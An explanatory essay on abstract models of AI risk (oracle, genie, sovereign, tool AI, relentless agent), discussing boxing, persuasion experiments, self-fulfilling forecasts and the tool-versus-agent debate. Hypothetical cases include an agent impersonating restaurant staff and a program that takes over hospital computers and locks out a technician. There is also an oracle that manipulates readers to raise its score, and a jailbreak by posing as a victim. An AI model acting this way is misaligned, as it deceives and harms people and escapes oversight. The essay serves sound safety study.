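# Oracle, genie and relentless agent: abstract models of the risk from advanced AI

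## The imagined machines and how they differ

People who argue about the risks of advanced AI often picture it as one of a few simple machines. An *oracle* answers questions and does nothing else. A *genie* carries out a request and then waits for the next one. A *literal genie* satisfies the words of a request, whether or not the result is what the person meant. A *relentless agent* keeps working to achieve its task, or to make success more certain, regardless of what else its work affects. Like the frictionless plane in physics, these abstract models leave out nearly everything about how a real system works so that people can reason about what remains.

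The early warnings about advanced AI came from people who had no capable system to study. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, traces the first warnings to fiction by Samuel Butler (1863) and Karel Čapek (1920), and then to the computer scientist Alan Turing in 1951. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, said the danger lay in the difficulty of making "the purpose put into the machine" match what people actually prefer. I. J. Good added in 1966 that a machine able to improve itself quickly might get out of control.

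Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and others who turned this worry into a research field in the early 2000s deliberately started early. The essayist Scott Alexander wrote in 2023 that they did so because, once powerful AIs existed, it might be too late to begin working out how to give them acceptable aims. So they speculated about the motives of systems whose workings they could not know.

Readers were already disputing whether this approach is sound in 2014, in the comments under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book. One reader defended it by noting that theorists found the first notable quantum algorithms long before anyone built a notable quantum computer. Another answered that theorists of computation reason about exact objects, such as Turing machines, while the book's machines are much vaguer. This reader had been picturing a chess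 program with many unspecified improvements, and could not be sure that the picture was free of human traits. The complaint seems fair. Bostrom himself warns in a note that the names are anthropomorphic and serve only as labels.

### Bostrom's four types

The usual list comes from chapter 10 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which distinguishes four types, or "castes":

- An oracle is a question-answering system. A mathematician enters a conjecture, and the oracle returns a proof or a disproof.
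- A genie is a command-executing system. A city orders a bridge, and the genie builds the bridge and then pauses.
- A sovereign acts in the world on broad, often long-range aims, without waiting for commands. A government switches it on with a mandate to reduce disease, and for decades afterwards the sovereign chooses and runs its own projects.
- A tool AI computes and displays results and has no aims of its own, as ordinary software does. A spreadsheet adds up a column of figures, and it makes no difference to the spreadsheet what anyone does with the total.

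Bostrom is mostly concerned with versions of these machines that far exceed human ability, but the definitions don't require that much ability. Grace notes that an AI that held an office job and never took over anything would still be a sovereign. One of her readers proposed industrial robots as present-day genies and self-driving cars as sovereigns.

Bostrom thinks the choice between an oracle, a genie and a sovereign matters less than one would expect, because each can stand in for the others. A genie whose owner only orders it to answer questions is in effect an oracle. An oracle can give step-by-step instructions for doing what a genie would have done, or even provide the source code for a genie. A sovereign whose only goal is to do what its owners would have commanded behaves much like a genie.

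The types differ in the precautions their builders can take. Builders can seal an oracle off from everything except a channel for questions and answers, which Bostrom calls boxing. They lose most of that protection with a genie, which needs some access to the world, and all of it with a sovereign. Bostrom still does not rank the oracle safest and the sovereign most dangerous, because an oracle or a genie gives enormous power to whoever controls it, while designers could in principle build a sovereign that favours nobody. He takes little comfort from tools either, since a powerful enough search for solutions can act like a goal. He leaves the question of which type is safest to further research.

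Yudkowsky sees a larger gap between the genie and the sovereign. *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, uses "task-directed AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean what Bostrom calls a genie. It suggests that aiming for a genie instead of a sovereign might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". A genie can check with its user before and during a task, it needs only enough power for the task, and its builders have to describe one safe outcome instead of everything people value.

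Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disputed this in the discussion below the entry, where he and Yudkowsky did not reach agreement. Christiano proposed taking any genie that is safe because it consults a person and altering it so that it rarely asks and otherwise acts on its prediction of the person's reply. The altered machine fails catastrophically only if a prediction is wrong or if the original genie would have failed too. He concluded that the human in the loop adds little safety, and that a machine that has to ask about every longer-term decision soon becomes impractical. Yudkowsky answered that predicting people well enough is itself a large part of the problem, and that "make this, and disturb as little as possible" is probably a good deal easier to specify. He put the chance that a sovereign is much harder to build at over 50 percent.

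Alexander's list of 2023 is shorter. It has three entries, all of which he illustrates with climate change. An *agent* has a built-in goal, say to stop global warming, and pursues it without further human intervention. A *genie* takes an order, say to write an angry letter to the coal industry and send it, and then awaits instructions. An *oracle* takes the question of how best to stop global warming, comes up with a plan, and awaits the next question. The tool has dropped out, and the agent is a wider category than Bostrom's sovereign because its goal can be narrow. The relentless agent belongs in this wider category: it may have only one small errand, and what makes it dangerous is how it goes about the errand. (Alexander gives the list in order to discuss a claim that language models are none of the three but simulators, which continue a text and can produce many characters without sharing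 their goals.)

### Output, stopping point and aim

The models are easier to tell apart by three properties than by their names: whether the system gives answers or takes actions, when it stops, and what determines its goal.

| Model | Puts out | Stops | What fixes its aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers | After each answer | Its builders set the aim of answering well; the user picks the question |
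| Genie | Actions | After each request | The latest request, as the genie interprets it |
| Relentless agent | Actions | Not while further effort could make success likelier | One task, from a user or from its builders |
| Sovereign | Actions | Never, by design | Broad aims from its builders |
| Tool AI | Results on display | At the end of the computation | It has no aim; the user has one |

The distinction between answers and actions is less sharp than it appears in the table. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent of formal theory as a system that issues actions to an unknown environment and receives observations and a reward in return. A sentence on a screen can be such an action, just as a signal to a motor can, as long as somebody reads the sentence and reacts.

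When a machine stops depends on what it counts as success, which a user cannot see from the outside. Arbital defines a genie's tasks as ones that a bounded amount of effort and resources can complete, in contrast to goals that more effort always fulfils further. "Produce a thousand bolts" sounds like a bounded task, but it is one only if the machine's measure of success stops rising at some point. If the machine measures how certain it is that there are a thousand bolts, that measure may never quite stop rising. A genie and a relentless agent can therefore receive the same request and behave identically until the thousandth bolt is made.

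Asking what fixed a system's aim assumes that it has one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. By this definition, a language model that has only learned to reproduce the patterns of human text is not goal-directed, though developers typically make it so by training it further to follow instructions and earn good ratings from people. Its aim then comes from both its training and the user's request, which makes the source less clear-cut than any in the table.

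Grace instead sorts Bostrom's types by how goal-directed a system is and how much ongoing say people have in what it does. She regards the two as rough substitutes, since the more a person directs a machine, the less the machine has to direct itself. Her exception is an "autonomous tool", such as a program that reads scientific papers all day and writes popular books without pursuing a goal.

### Misreading a request and overdoing it

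Accounts of AI going wrong often conflate misreading a request with pursuing it too hard. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant for a table at a certain restaurant on Friday, and the restaurant is full. One assistant misreads the request and books a table at another restaurant of the same name, two hundred miles away. Another understands the request and the reason for it, but pursues it too hard by phoning the other guests, pretending to be the restaurant, and cancelling their reservations until a table comes free.

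In the case of the telephone calls, the customer had an *unstated constraint*, a limit that a person takes for granted and leaves out of the request. Nobody says "and don't impersonate the staff". An assistant might make the calls because it has misread the request and has no idea that the customer would object. It might also know this and make the calls anyway, because nothing in its goal gives the objection any weight. Better understanding of language and of people fixes only the first problem.

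The literal genie comes from old tales of wishes that come true in the wrong way, which are mostly about misreading the wish. The relentless agent represents a machine that pursues its task too far. In its September 2026 assessment of four break-ins by its Claude models, Anthropic made a related distinction between biased reading of evidence and recklessness in pursuit of a task.

### Objective, utility function and expected utility

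The *objective* of a system is what its makers build or train it to achieve. When they, or a theorist, write the objective down as a number for each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes, the result is a *utility function*. Actions rarely have certain results, so a system of this kind needs a way to compare gambles. The standard rule is to multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability given the action, and add up the products. The sum is the *expected utility* of the action:

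$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Here $a$ is an action, $o$ ranges over the possible outcomes, $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of $o$ if the system takes action $a$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of $o$. An *expected-utility maximiser* takes whichever action has the highest sum.

In the restaurant case, let the utility be 1 if the customer gets the table and 0 otherwise. Joining the waiting list gives a 60 percent chance of a table, and cancelling other people's bookings gives 95 percent.

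- Waiting list: 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 0 = 0.60
- Cancelling bookings: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95

The maximiser makes the calls because its utility function doesn't include the other guests, not out of ill will or because it has misunderstood anyone. Suppose the designer subtracts 0.2 from the utility of any outcome that involves deceiving people. Cancelling now scores 0.75, which is still higher than the waiting list's 0.60. The machine prefers the waiting list only if the deduction exceeds 0.35, the difference between the two chances of success. Even then, the deduction covers only deception. If bribing the head waiter works nine times in ten, bribery scores 0.90, because the designer hasn't subtracted anything for it.

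Theorists have taken the same rule to its limit. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI, an ideal agent that starts out knowing nothing about its world. It considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives simpler ones more weight, revises the weights as observations come in, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. No other agent does better on average across all those environments under the same initial weighting. But no computer can run AIXI, and Genewein and colleagues say that a significant gap remains between this theory and the practice of building AI. Developers trained the language models of 2026 against various kinds of scores rather than writing a utility function into them, and whether a model trained this way maximises anything is a separate question.

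### What a model of this kind can show

The restaurant calculation shows that a system will make the calls if it picks the action with the highest expected utility, its utility function omits the other guests, and it can make the calls and rates them more likely to succeed than its other options. This is useful to know, partly because none of these conditions involves malice or stupidity. But the calculation is not evidence that any actual booking assistant meets the conditions, which would require studying the assistants themselves.

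An argument of this form is easiest to check when its assumptions are stated. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the case for catastrophe into six premises, so a reader who rejects the conclusion can say which premise they think is false. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that the classic case for disaster has an unstated assumption, that an AI pursues a single, coherent, narrow goal. He wrote that his company's researchers find instead that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives and personas from the text they learn from, and that later training selects among these more than it installs a new goal. He accuses the pessimists of mistaking a vague conceptual argument for definitive proof.

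Defenders of the older argument reply that they argued at length that very capable systems would become single-minded, and did not make it a hidden assumption. If they are right, Amodei's observations of present models do not refute them, though the pessimists then need to say when the change should begin to show. Amodei himself holds a weaker version of the worry. He expects trained models to develop many strange behaviours for many reasons, some of which will be coherent, persistent and destructive. He thinks this is enough for serious danger, without any single account of how it comes about.

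## The oracle: how a system that only answers can do harm

The oracle looks the least able to do harm of the imagined machines. Researchers have proposed building one for that reason, to use a very capable AI without letting it act. In *Thinking inside the box*, the standard treatment of the idea, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) concluded that even a machine this limited "presents considerable challenges".

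### Kinds of oracle

Oracles differ in how much an answer can contain. A yes/no oracle can only say whether a bridge will stand, while an open-ended oracle can explain how to build it, with drawings, a list of parts and a long explanation of the design.

Oracles also differ in what they know about. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, point out that "oracle" can also have a weaker meaning: a component that people or a larger system consult on one subject. Their example is a computer algebra system, which can work out integrals for physicists. They think flaws in such a program pose little risk while people use it only within its subject, but become dangerous when a more general system exploits them and gives the user answers that are hard to check.

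Sarma and Hay doubted that the question-answering products of their day, such as IBM's Watson, were worth studying as oracles, because the designs varied so much and seemed unlikely to last. That judgement is now out of date. A chatbot without tools, which only replies to what people type, is the nearest thing in wide use to an open-ended oracle, and researchers run experiments on chatbots in this role.

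### The case for safety

The case for the oracle rests on about five premises, which its supporters seldom write out:

1. The system affects the world only through its answers.
2. A person reads each answer and decides what to do with it.
3. That person can recognise a harmful answer, and will disregard it.
4. That person means no harm.
5. The system gains nothing from one decision over another, so it has no reason to slant its answers.

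If all five premises hold, harm can come only from an honest mistake or bad luck. The system only gives answers, by definition. A person decides what to do with each answer unless someone connects the output directly to other software, which there is commercial pressure to do. The remaining premises concern the reader and the system's training, and any of them can fail even if the system only gives answers.

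Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, adds that builders would have less to specify for a safe oracle than for a safe autonomous AI. Libertarians, communists, Kantians and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI to carry their own values, so each group would build a different machine and call it safe. They would all describe a safe oracle the same way, as a system that stays where it is and answers accurately. Because human values take so much detail to describe, Armstrong estimates that a safe oracle is many orders of magnitude easier to build than a safe autonomous AI, though he warns against taking the estimate too literally. The argument assumes that "answers accurately" fully describes what people want from an oracle.

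### Answers that persuade

In 2013, Armstrong's main worry about oracles was persuasion. He had no system to test this on, but he thought a very capable oracle could tailor its arguments to each listener, exploit rivalries within an institution, and offer a world without poverty or disease to anyone who gave it more power.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, have since measured how current models compare with people who persuade for a living or for sport. They ran 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on opinion, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI, typically for about a quarter of an hour, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The AI systems moved opinion further than every group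 of humans:

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations, but it brought no statistically clear improvement. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across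 all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

The AI was also better at raising money. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. When the researchers followed up five to ten months later, however, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

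Persuasion can be part of an oracle's job, as when it talks a patient out of a useless treatment. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgement by deceiving them. But the same persuasive skill can also promote falsehoods. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue for or against it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Instructing them to give only accurate information sharply weakened the case for the conspiracy, which suggests that builders can reduce the problem, at least while they control the instructions.

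People in these studies knew what they were there to discuss. An oracle that slanted its everyday answers would have fewer chances to persuade. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this kind of persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot service, let participants get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's own view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

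Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In votes on a monthly payment of $1,500, these shifts correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the smaller one can't be distinguished from zero. The covert chatbot had little effect mostly because it had few chances to raise the subject. Forty percent of its users never had a conversation in which it mentioned basic income, even after the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the service to encourage such conversations.

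Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, concludes more broadly that the persuasive power seen in studies has not carried over into the world. But the figure of 1 point may understate the risk from an oracle, because Velez's users were mostly asking about other things. Asking an oracle whether to close a factory is closer to the open conversation, since the person has already raised the subject, wants to hear the arguments, and will probably read a long answer.

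In all these experiments, people told the AI to persuade. The results therefore show that the AI can persuade, but not whether an oracle would ever have its own reason to do so.

### Answers that do damage when followed

Suppose an engineer asks an oracle for a cheaper alloy for the cables of a bridge. The answer meets every figure in the request, but nine years later the cables corrode in the sea air. The oracle may have been wrong about the alloy, or the engineer may have left out the sea because it seemed too obvious to mention. The flaw may also have been deliberate, which is the case that worried Armstrong. He wrote that an oracle with aims of its own could give its users brilliant technology with "undetectable poison pills". The engineer would receive the same specifications in each case, and so could not tell from them which had happened.

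The reader's judgement offers more protection in some subjects than in others. A mathematician can run a formal proof through a theorem prover, a program that checks every step from the axioms, and then doesn't need to trust whoever wrote it. Sarma and Hay want builders to join computer algebra systems to theorem provers for this reason. Nobody has an equivalent for alloys or economic policy. In the persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and a participant's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The participants were members of the public with no duty to check anything, and an engineer should do better. But an oracle is most valuable on questions its users cannot answer themselves, and they are often least able to check its answers to those questions.

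Dependence also weakens the reader's veto. Armstrong pointed out that an oracle could become so important to the economy that nobody would dare to turn it off, whatever it did. People would still read its answers before acting on them, but they would depend on the oracle too much to reject them.

### Answers that help an attacker

An accurate answer can also go to someone who will misuse it. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it declined. When they wrote instead as someone who expected such treatment from a coworker and wanted to prepare for it, the model listed tactics, such as publicly correcting a person over small things. Someone who wants to mistreat a coworker can therefore get the list by posing as the victim.

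Even a cleverer oracle cannot always find advice that helps the victim and is useless to the bully. Mattsson and colleagues proved this using a game between a defender and an attacker, in which whatever one gains the other loses. Each player has a strategy that does best against the other's strongest play. Computing either strategy from scratch can take a long time. But once someone knows the defender's best strategy, they can find the attacker's by solving a system of linear equations, which is generally thought to be a much easier problem. So if an oracle's public advice is good enough to let the defender play perfectly in every such game, an attacker who computes at least as well as the defender can use it to play perfectly too.

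Their simplest example involves information instead of computation. Two people look for a treasure that is equally likely to be in either of two places, and each may search one place. If only one of them finds it, that person gets 1. If both find it, they get half each.

- No advice: each player expects 0.5.
- The oracle tells only the defender where to look: the defender expects 0.75.
- The oracle tells both: each expects 0.5 again.

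The proof shows only that an oracle cannot help the defender perfectly in every case, so modest help may still be possible. When asked for a reply that would help only a sincere person, the model suggested keeping brief notes and talking to a trusted colleague, which is more useful to a victim than to a bully. In some games, the oracle can help the defender fully without helping the attacker, by revealing some facts and withholding others. The proof also does not apply when users are vetted, because the advice is then no longer public. Mattsson and colleagues note that some companies already restrict their newest models to approved customers.

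They also object to the whole idea of an oracle. If somebody can build one, others can presumably build more, so nobody should count on there being a single, isolated machine. They ask why a system that capable would not act directly. They doubt that defenders would remain defenders, because advice good enough to protect them may also be good enough for them to attack with. And an oracle that gives attackers less help than defenders must already have something like good values.

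This last objection bears on Armstrong's claim that a libertarian and a communist would specify the same safe oracle. They would if they asked only for accuracy, but that oracle would also answer a poisoner accurately. If they also wanted it to favour the right people, they would have to agree on who those people are. An oracle that answers only its builders leaves that decision to them.

### Forecasts that bring about what they forecast

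A newspaper asks an oracle how likely a bank is to suffer a run, and prints the answer, which the bank's depositors read. Suppose that either of two forecasts would be accurate if printed. If the paper prints 10%, few depositors worry, and the chance of a run is 10%. If it prints 98%, nearly all of them hurry to withdraw their money, and the chance is 98%.

The builders score the oracle by squared error. If the forecast is $p$, the penalty is $(1-p)^2$ when a run happens and $p^2$ when it does not. For a forecast that comes true, a run happens with probability $p$, so the expected penalty is

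$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

- Printing 10%: 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09
- Printing 98%: 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196

Each forecast is honest in the sense that it matches the chance of a run once it is published. An oracle that picks the one with the lowest expected penalty announces 98% and causes the run, because expected squared error is lower for near-certain events and this forecast can make the run nearly certain. The oracle needs no aim beyond forecasting well to have a reason to steer people.

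Other ways of scoring have the same defect. Squared error is a *strictly proper* scoring rule, which means that a forecaster who cannot influence the outcome does best by reporting exactly what it believes. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* (Treutlein, Hudson and Oesterheld, 2022) proves that under any such rule, a self-fulfilling forecast scores worse than all higher self-fulfilling forecasts or worse than all lower ones, so the rule favours an extreme. Builders can choose which extreme by choosing the rule. For example, one strictly proper rule gives a self-fulfilling forecast an expected score of $(1-p)^2$, which is 0.81 for the 10% forecast and 0.0004 for the 98% one, so the oracle would give the 10% forecast and the bank would stay open. But the builders would then need to know which outcome they want for each question, which the oracle was supposed to make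 unnecessary.

The best-scoring forecast need not even be honest. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a bank with three self-fulfilling forecasts, 10%, 60% and 90%. Their formula for the depositors' reaction also gives the effect of announcing that a run is certain:

| Forecast printed | Chance of a run afterwards | Expected penalty |
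|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The forecast of 100% is slightly inaccurate, but it scores better than all three honest forecasts. It makes the run more likely, and under squared error this gain outweighs the loss from the inaccuracy. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under fairly mild assumptions about how the world reacts, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches what the forecaster believes after making it.

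Treutlein and colleagues explain the result with the example of a trader who owns many securities that pay out if a certain candidate wins an election. The trader may take a small loss by buying a few more above their fair price, if the higher price makes a win more likely and so raises the value of the securities the trader already owns. They conclude that an oracle of this sort in effect behaves like an agent, because it shapes the world to raise its score.

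Even when only one honest forecast is available, a dishonest one can score better. Imagine a bank with calmer depositors, where every four points added to the forecast add one point to the chance of a run, and 60% is the only forecast that comes true. Printing 60% gives an expected penalty of 0.24. Printing 65% raises the chance of a run to 61.25% and lowers the expected penalty to about 0.239. That forecast is off by less than four points, but the error can be larger. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes and randomly chosen reactions, Oesterheld and colleagues found an average distance of 0.10 between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it produced.

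For questions with two possible answers, some scoring rules can make the error as small as one likes. These rules are impractical, because accuracy near some probabilities has to count exponentially more than accuracy near others. For questions with three or more possible answers, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

The argument assumes that the oracle takes its own influence into account when it picks a forecast. Whether a real system would do so depends on its training. Treutlein, Oesterheld and their colleagues suggest that an AI trained only on historical data may never learn to, because its forecasts had no effect on that data. They also describe a training method that avoids rewarding influence. The trainer holds the depositors' latest reaction fixed, adjusts the forecast to match it, lets the depositors react to the new forecast, and repeats. At the bank in the table,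 a first forecast of 30% leads to 24.6%, then to 19.5%, and eventually settles at 10%. A first forecast of 70% climbs to 90%. Both end points are honest forecasts, and which one the process reaches depends on the first forecast, not on the score. This is less worrying than an oracle that seeks out the run, but a bank whose first forecast is too high will probably still fail.

### Scoring the unread answer, and shortening the answer

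In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed two designs for an oracle that has no reason, or no opportunity, to manipulate its readers. As a worst case, they assumed that some answer the oracle could give would successfully manipulate the readers.

Their *counterfactual oracle* earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. A user asks for some measurable quantity $F$, such as a company's profit next year, and the oracle gives an answer $o$. A random draw then decides what happens. Usually the oracle shuts down at once with no reward, and only afterwards do people see the answer. Occasionally an *erasure* takes place. In that case nobody ever sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the true value of $F$ and scores the answer against it. The reward is

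$$R = I_E \cdot S(F, o)$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there is not, and $S$ is a proper scoring rule. The oracle does best by giving the value of $F$ that it expects in the event of an erasure. Causing a bank run would earn it nothing, because in every case that pays, the newspaper has printed no forecast.

The design removes the oracle's motive for steering people, but its answer can still affect them. If a bank run was 70% likely anyway, the oracle answers 70%, and depositors who read that may well withdraw their money and make the bank fail. The answer also assumes that nobody reads it, so it can be wrong once it is published. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the public saw a forecast, the company earned 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the forecast.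 A company that would have earned 6, and was forecast to earn 6, therefore earned 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but never on published ones.

The design also has practical drawbacks. The oracle learns only from the rare erased answers. The automatic system must be able to measure the outcome, so a question about whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. Users also must not put an erased question to a second oracle, because the first could anticipate this, and its answer would then describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

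The *low-bandwidth oracle* takes the opposite approach. People read its answer, but it has to choose from a short list that they drew up beforehand and consider harmless. It might pick one company from a list of $n$, with a reward that depends on the rank $r$ of that company's shares a week later:

$$R = \frac{n - r}{n - 1}$$

The best performer earns 1 and the worst earns 0. An answer from a list of harmless ones has no room for a persuasive essay or a booby-trapped design. The persuasion experiments partly support this approach, because limiting the AI's output removed its advantage over the debaters. But the AI still changed opinions about as much as the debaters did, using replies of around fifty words, so the list would have to be much more restrictive than that limit.

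The user learns very little from such short answers, and splitting a long answer among several oracles can reintroduce the danger. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine a question with 1,024 possible answers, put to two oracles that supply five binary digits each. Two harmless halves may combine into a harmful answer, so the users have to check and reward the first half before they ask for the second. The reward must also cover only one answer at a time, because otherwise a single oracle could spread a harmful message over many replies. The reward can, however, rest on human judgement. A funder could ask which of several research projects is most promising, pay for that one and another chosen at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out than the random one.

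Limiting the oracle to a short list of answers does not prevent self-fulfilling predictions. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking only questions for which the best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it. The question about the first bank fails this test if a run is unlikely when the paper prints nothing. Suppose the oracle can say only yes or no, is rewarded for being right, and affects depositors as the two printed forecasts did. It would be right 90 times in 100 if it said no and 98 times if it said yes, so it says yes.

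## Whether an answering system stays one: the tool AI debate

Armstrong and O'Rorke's oracles need restraints because each earns a reward for its answers. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) proposed a machine with nothing to gain from its answers, which he called a tool. Karnofsky helped to run GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and was explaining why he would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. He complained that the institute simply assumed advanced AI would be an agent. The institute's executive director read a draft and conceded that either the complaint was correct or the institute had not yet answered it clearly in writing.

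### The route planner and Yudkowsky's reply

Karnofsky's model for tool AI was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another, and the program has no reason to trick anyone into taking it.

In Karnofsky's account, both tools and agents first calculate, from a fixed set of data, which action would most increase some quantity. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows the user the action, its likely effects and the other options that scored well. Programmers can separate the calculation from what follows in nearly all modern software, so Karnofsky expected that they could run even a very advanced AI as a tool. It might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but it would have no motive to deceive. He thought an agent with carefully designed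 goals would be far more dangerous, and put the chance of disaster above 90 percent even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument that it was safe.

Yudkowsky replied the same year that a tool might turn out to be the best design, but that building one would raise many of the same problems as building an agent. Karnofsky had sketched a program that goes through every possible action and reports the best. No computer could do that for a hard problem, and even Google Maps does not check every route. Yudkowsky gave the example of the Rubik's Cube, where researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. A machine that improves on such results has to do original research and write its own programs, which is much more than scoring a list of possible actions.

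Yudkowsky also doubted that a tool could explain its answers. A chess computer's reason for moving a pawn is a tree of billions of positions. If a tool proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, doctors cannot tell from the sequence whether the protein will fold as promised. The builders might then tell the tool to prefer plans that people understand or approve of, but the plans' scores would then depend on how people react to them. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong argued that if a tool ranks its plans by whether people agree with the summaries, the top plan could be to kill everyone, with the summary "cure all humans".

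The two men also disagreed about ordinary software. Karnofsky thought that practically all of it can run as a tool and usually does. Yudkowsky answered that people notice the programs that show them suggestions and forget the rest, such as those that reallocate a computer's memory or adjust a car's fuel mix without anyone's approval.

Karnofsky's argument is strongest for programs that people write line by line, because a programmer can see where the calculation ends. It is weaker for neural networks, whose developers set up the training but do not write the resulting steps. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restates Yudkowsky's side of the debate for neural networks. It argues that engineers cannot make an AI a docile tool just by wanting one, because training for effectiveness tends to make systems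 more driven. Experiments can test this claim about training.

### When a search does the work of a goal

Bostrom's doubt about tools concerns the search itself. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, quotes the argument at length, and a small case shows how it works. A hospital asks a program for a rota of night shifts by six o'clock. The programmer has specified only what counts as a valid rota and has left the program to find one. To search efficiently, the program first plans its search: which wards to settle first, what data to fetch, how to use its computing time. It ranks these search plans by their chance of success:

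| Search plan | Chance of a valid rota by six |
|---|---|
| Try rotas at random | 30% |
| Start with the wards that have fewest staff | 70% |
| Do the same on every computer in the hospital | 95% |
| Also lock out the technician who might interrupt | 97% |

The last two plans score highest because computing power and freedom from interruption help with almost any search, even though nobody gave this program the goal of acquiring computers. Both are *instrumental goals*, which are worth seeking because they help with many other goals. Bostrom's own example is a plan that begins by acquiring more computing resources and eliminating "potential interrupters (such as human beings)".

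The rota program does harm only if three conditions hold, however. Its search must include plans for taking over other computers, which a route planner's search over roads does not. It must have the means to use those computers, and it must carry out its search plans without showing them to anyone. Karnofsky's tool would not meet the last condition. It would treat its data as fixed, except perhaps for a few safe ways of fetching more, and would print any further request for a person to consider. The same rule could cover computers and user accounts.

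Bostrom is right that lacking a goal does not make a powerful search safe, but strict limits on what the search may touch could make it safe. He concluded that if a tool needs a search this powerful, its builders would do better to design an agent openly, because they could then see more easily which criteria decide what it does, but this follows only if the limits are likely to fail.

The answer itself can also turn a tool into an agent. Suppose the hospital asks for a plan to keep every night shift filled all winter. The program is one of the hospital's resources, so the best plan may be to let it assign shifts, message the staff and hire temporary nurses without waiting for approval. Armstrong argued in *Tools want to become agents* that for almost any goal, a clever enough planner would find that its best plan was to become an agent with that goal.

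A reader objected that Google Maps does not give the route to Timbuktu when someone asks the way to Tunbridge Wells, and that a tool told to suggest a plan and stop will stop. Armstrong answered that the tool may stop, but only after it has suggested the plan that makes it an agent. He granted that toy examples are easy to construct and that the real question is how far they generalise. The hospital's program could suggest such a plan without a hidden motive, and a manager might well approve it because it would save money and fill the shifts.

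### Why people might choose agents

Gwern's main argument is about that manager. It has four premises:

1. An answer pays off only when somebody acts on it.
2. A system that acts on its own answers is faster than one that waits for a person.
3. Choosing what to read, compute or test is also a kind of action, and a system that makes these choices gives better answers.
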